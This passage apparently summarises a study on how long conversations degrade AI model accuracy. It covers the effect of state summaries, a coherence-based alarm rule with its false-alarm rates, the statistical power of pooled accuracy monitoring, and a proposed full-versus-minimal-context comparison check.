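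The conversation caused the loss, not harder questions. When the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, its accuracy over the 100 turns was 0.52 higher on average. Two other models gained 0.55 and 0.59. The models were fairly small, and the tasks all involved arithmetic and record-keeping, so stronger models might not collapse in this way. Even so, one counterexample is enough to show that stable answers can be wrong.

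The study also tested an alarm rule based on coherence, in conversations where the model received the correct summary and the questions became harder at set times. For two models, the rule raised an alarm in 11 and 16 of 18 conversations with such a change. But it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations in which the difficulty stayed constant, which makes the detection rates less impressive.

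Accuracy was hard to monitor within a single conversation. With a window of 20 turns and an initial accuracy of 80%, a single test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if accuracy falls by at least 24 percentage points. Pooling the same turns from six conversations reduces this minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 conversations reduces it to 5. A company with many users could pool conversations this way if it could score them.

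Another option is to ask the model the same question twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the necessary facts, and compare the answers. A disagreement would suggest that the conversation had caused an error, even if nobody knew the correct answer. The comparison might also have exposed the bug in resumed Claude Code sessions. The study recommends such comparisons but tested only a simpler version, which recorded whether the model was ready to answer, and it gave no early warning.
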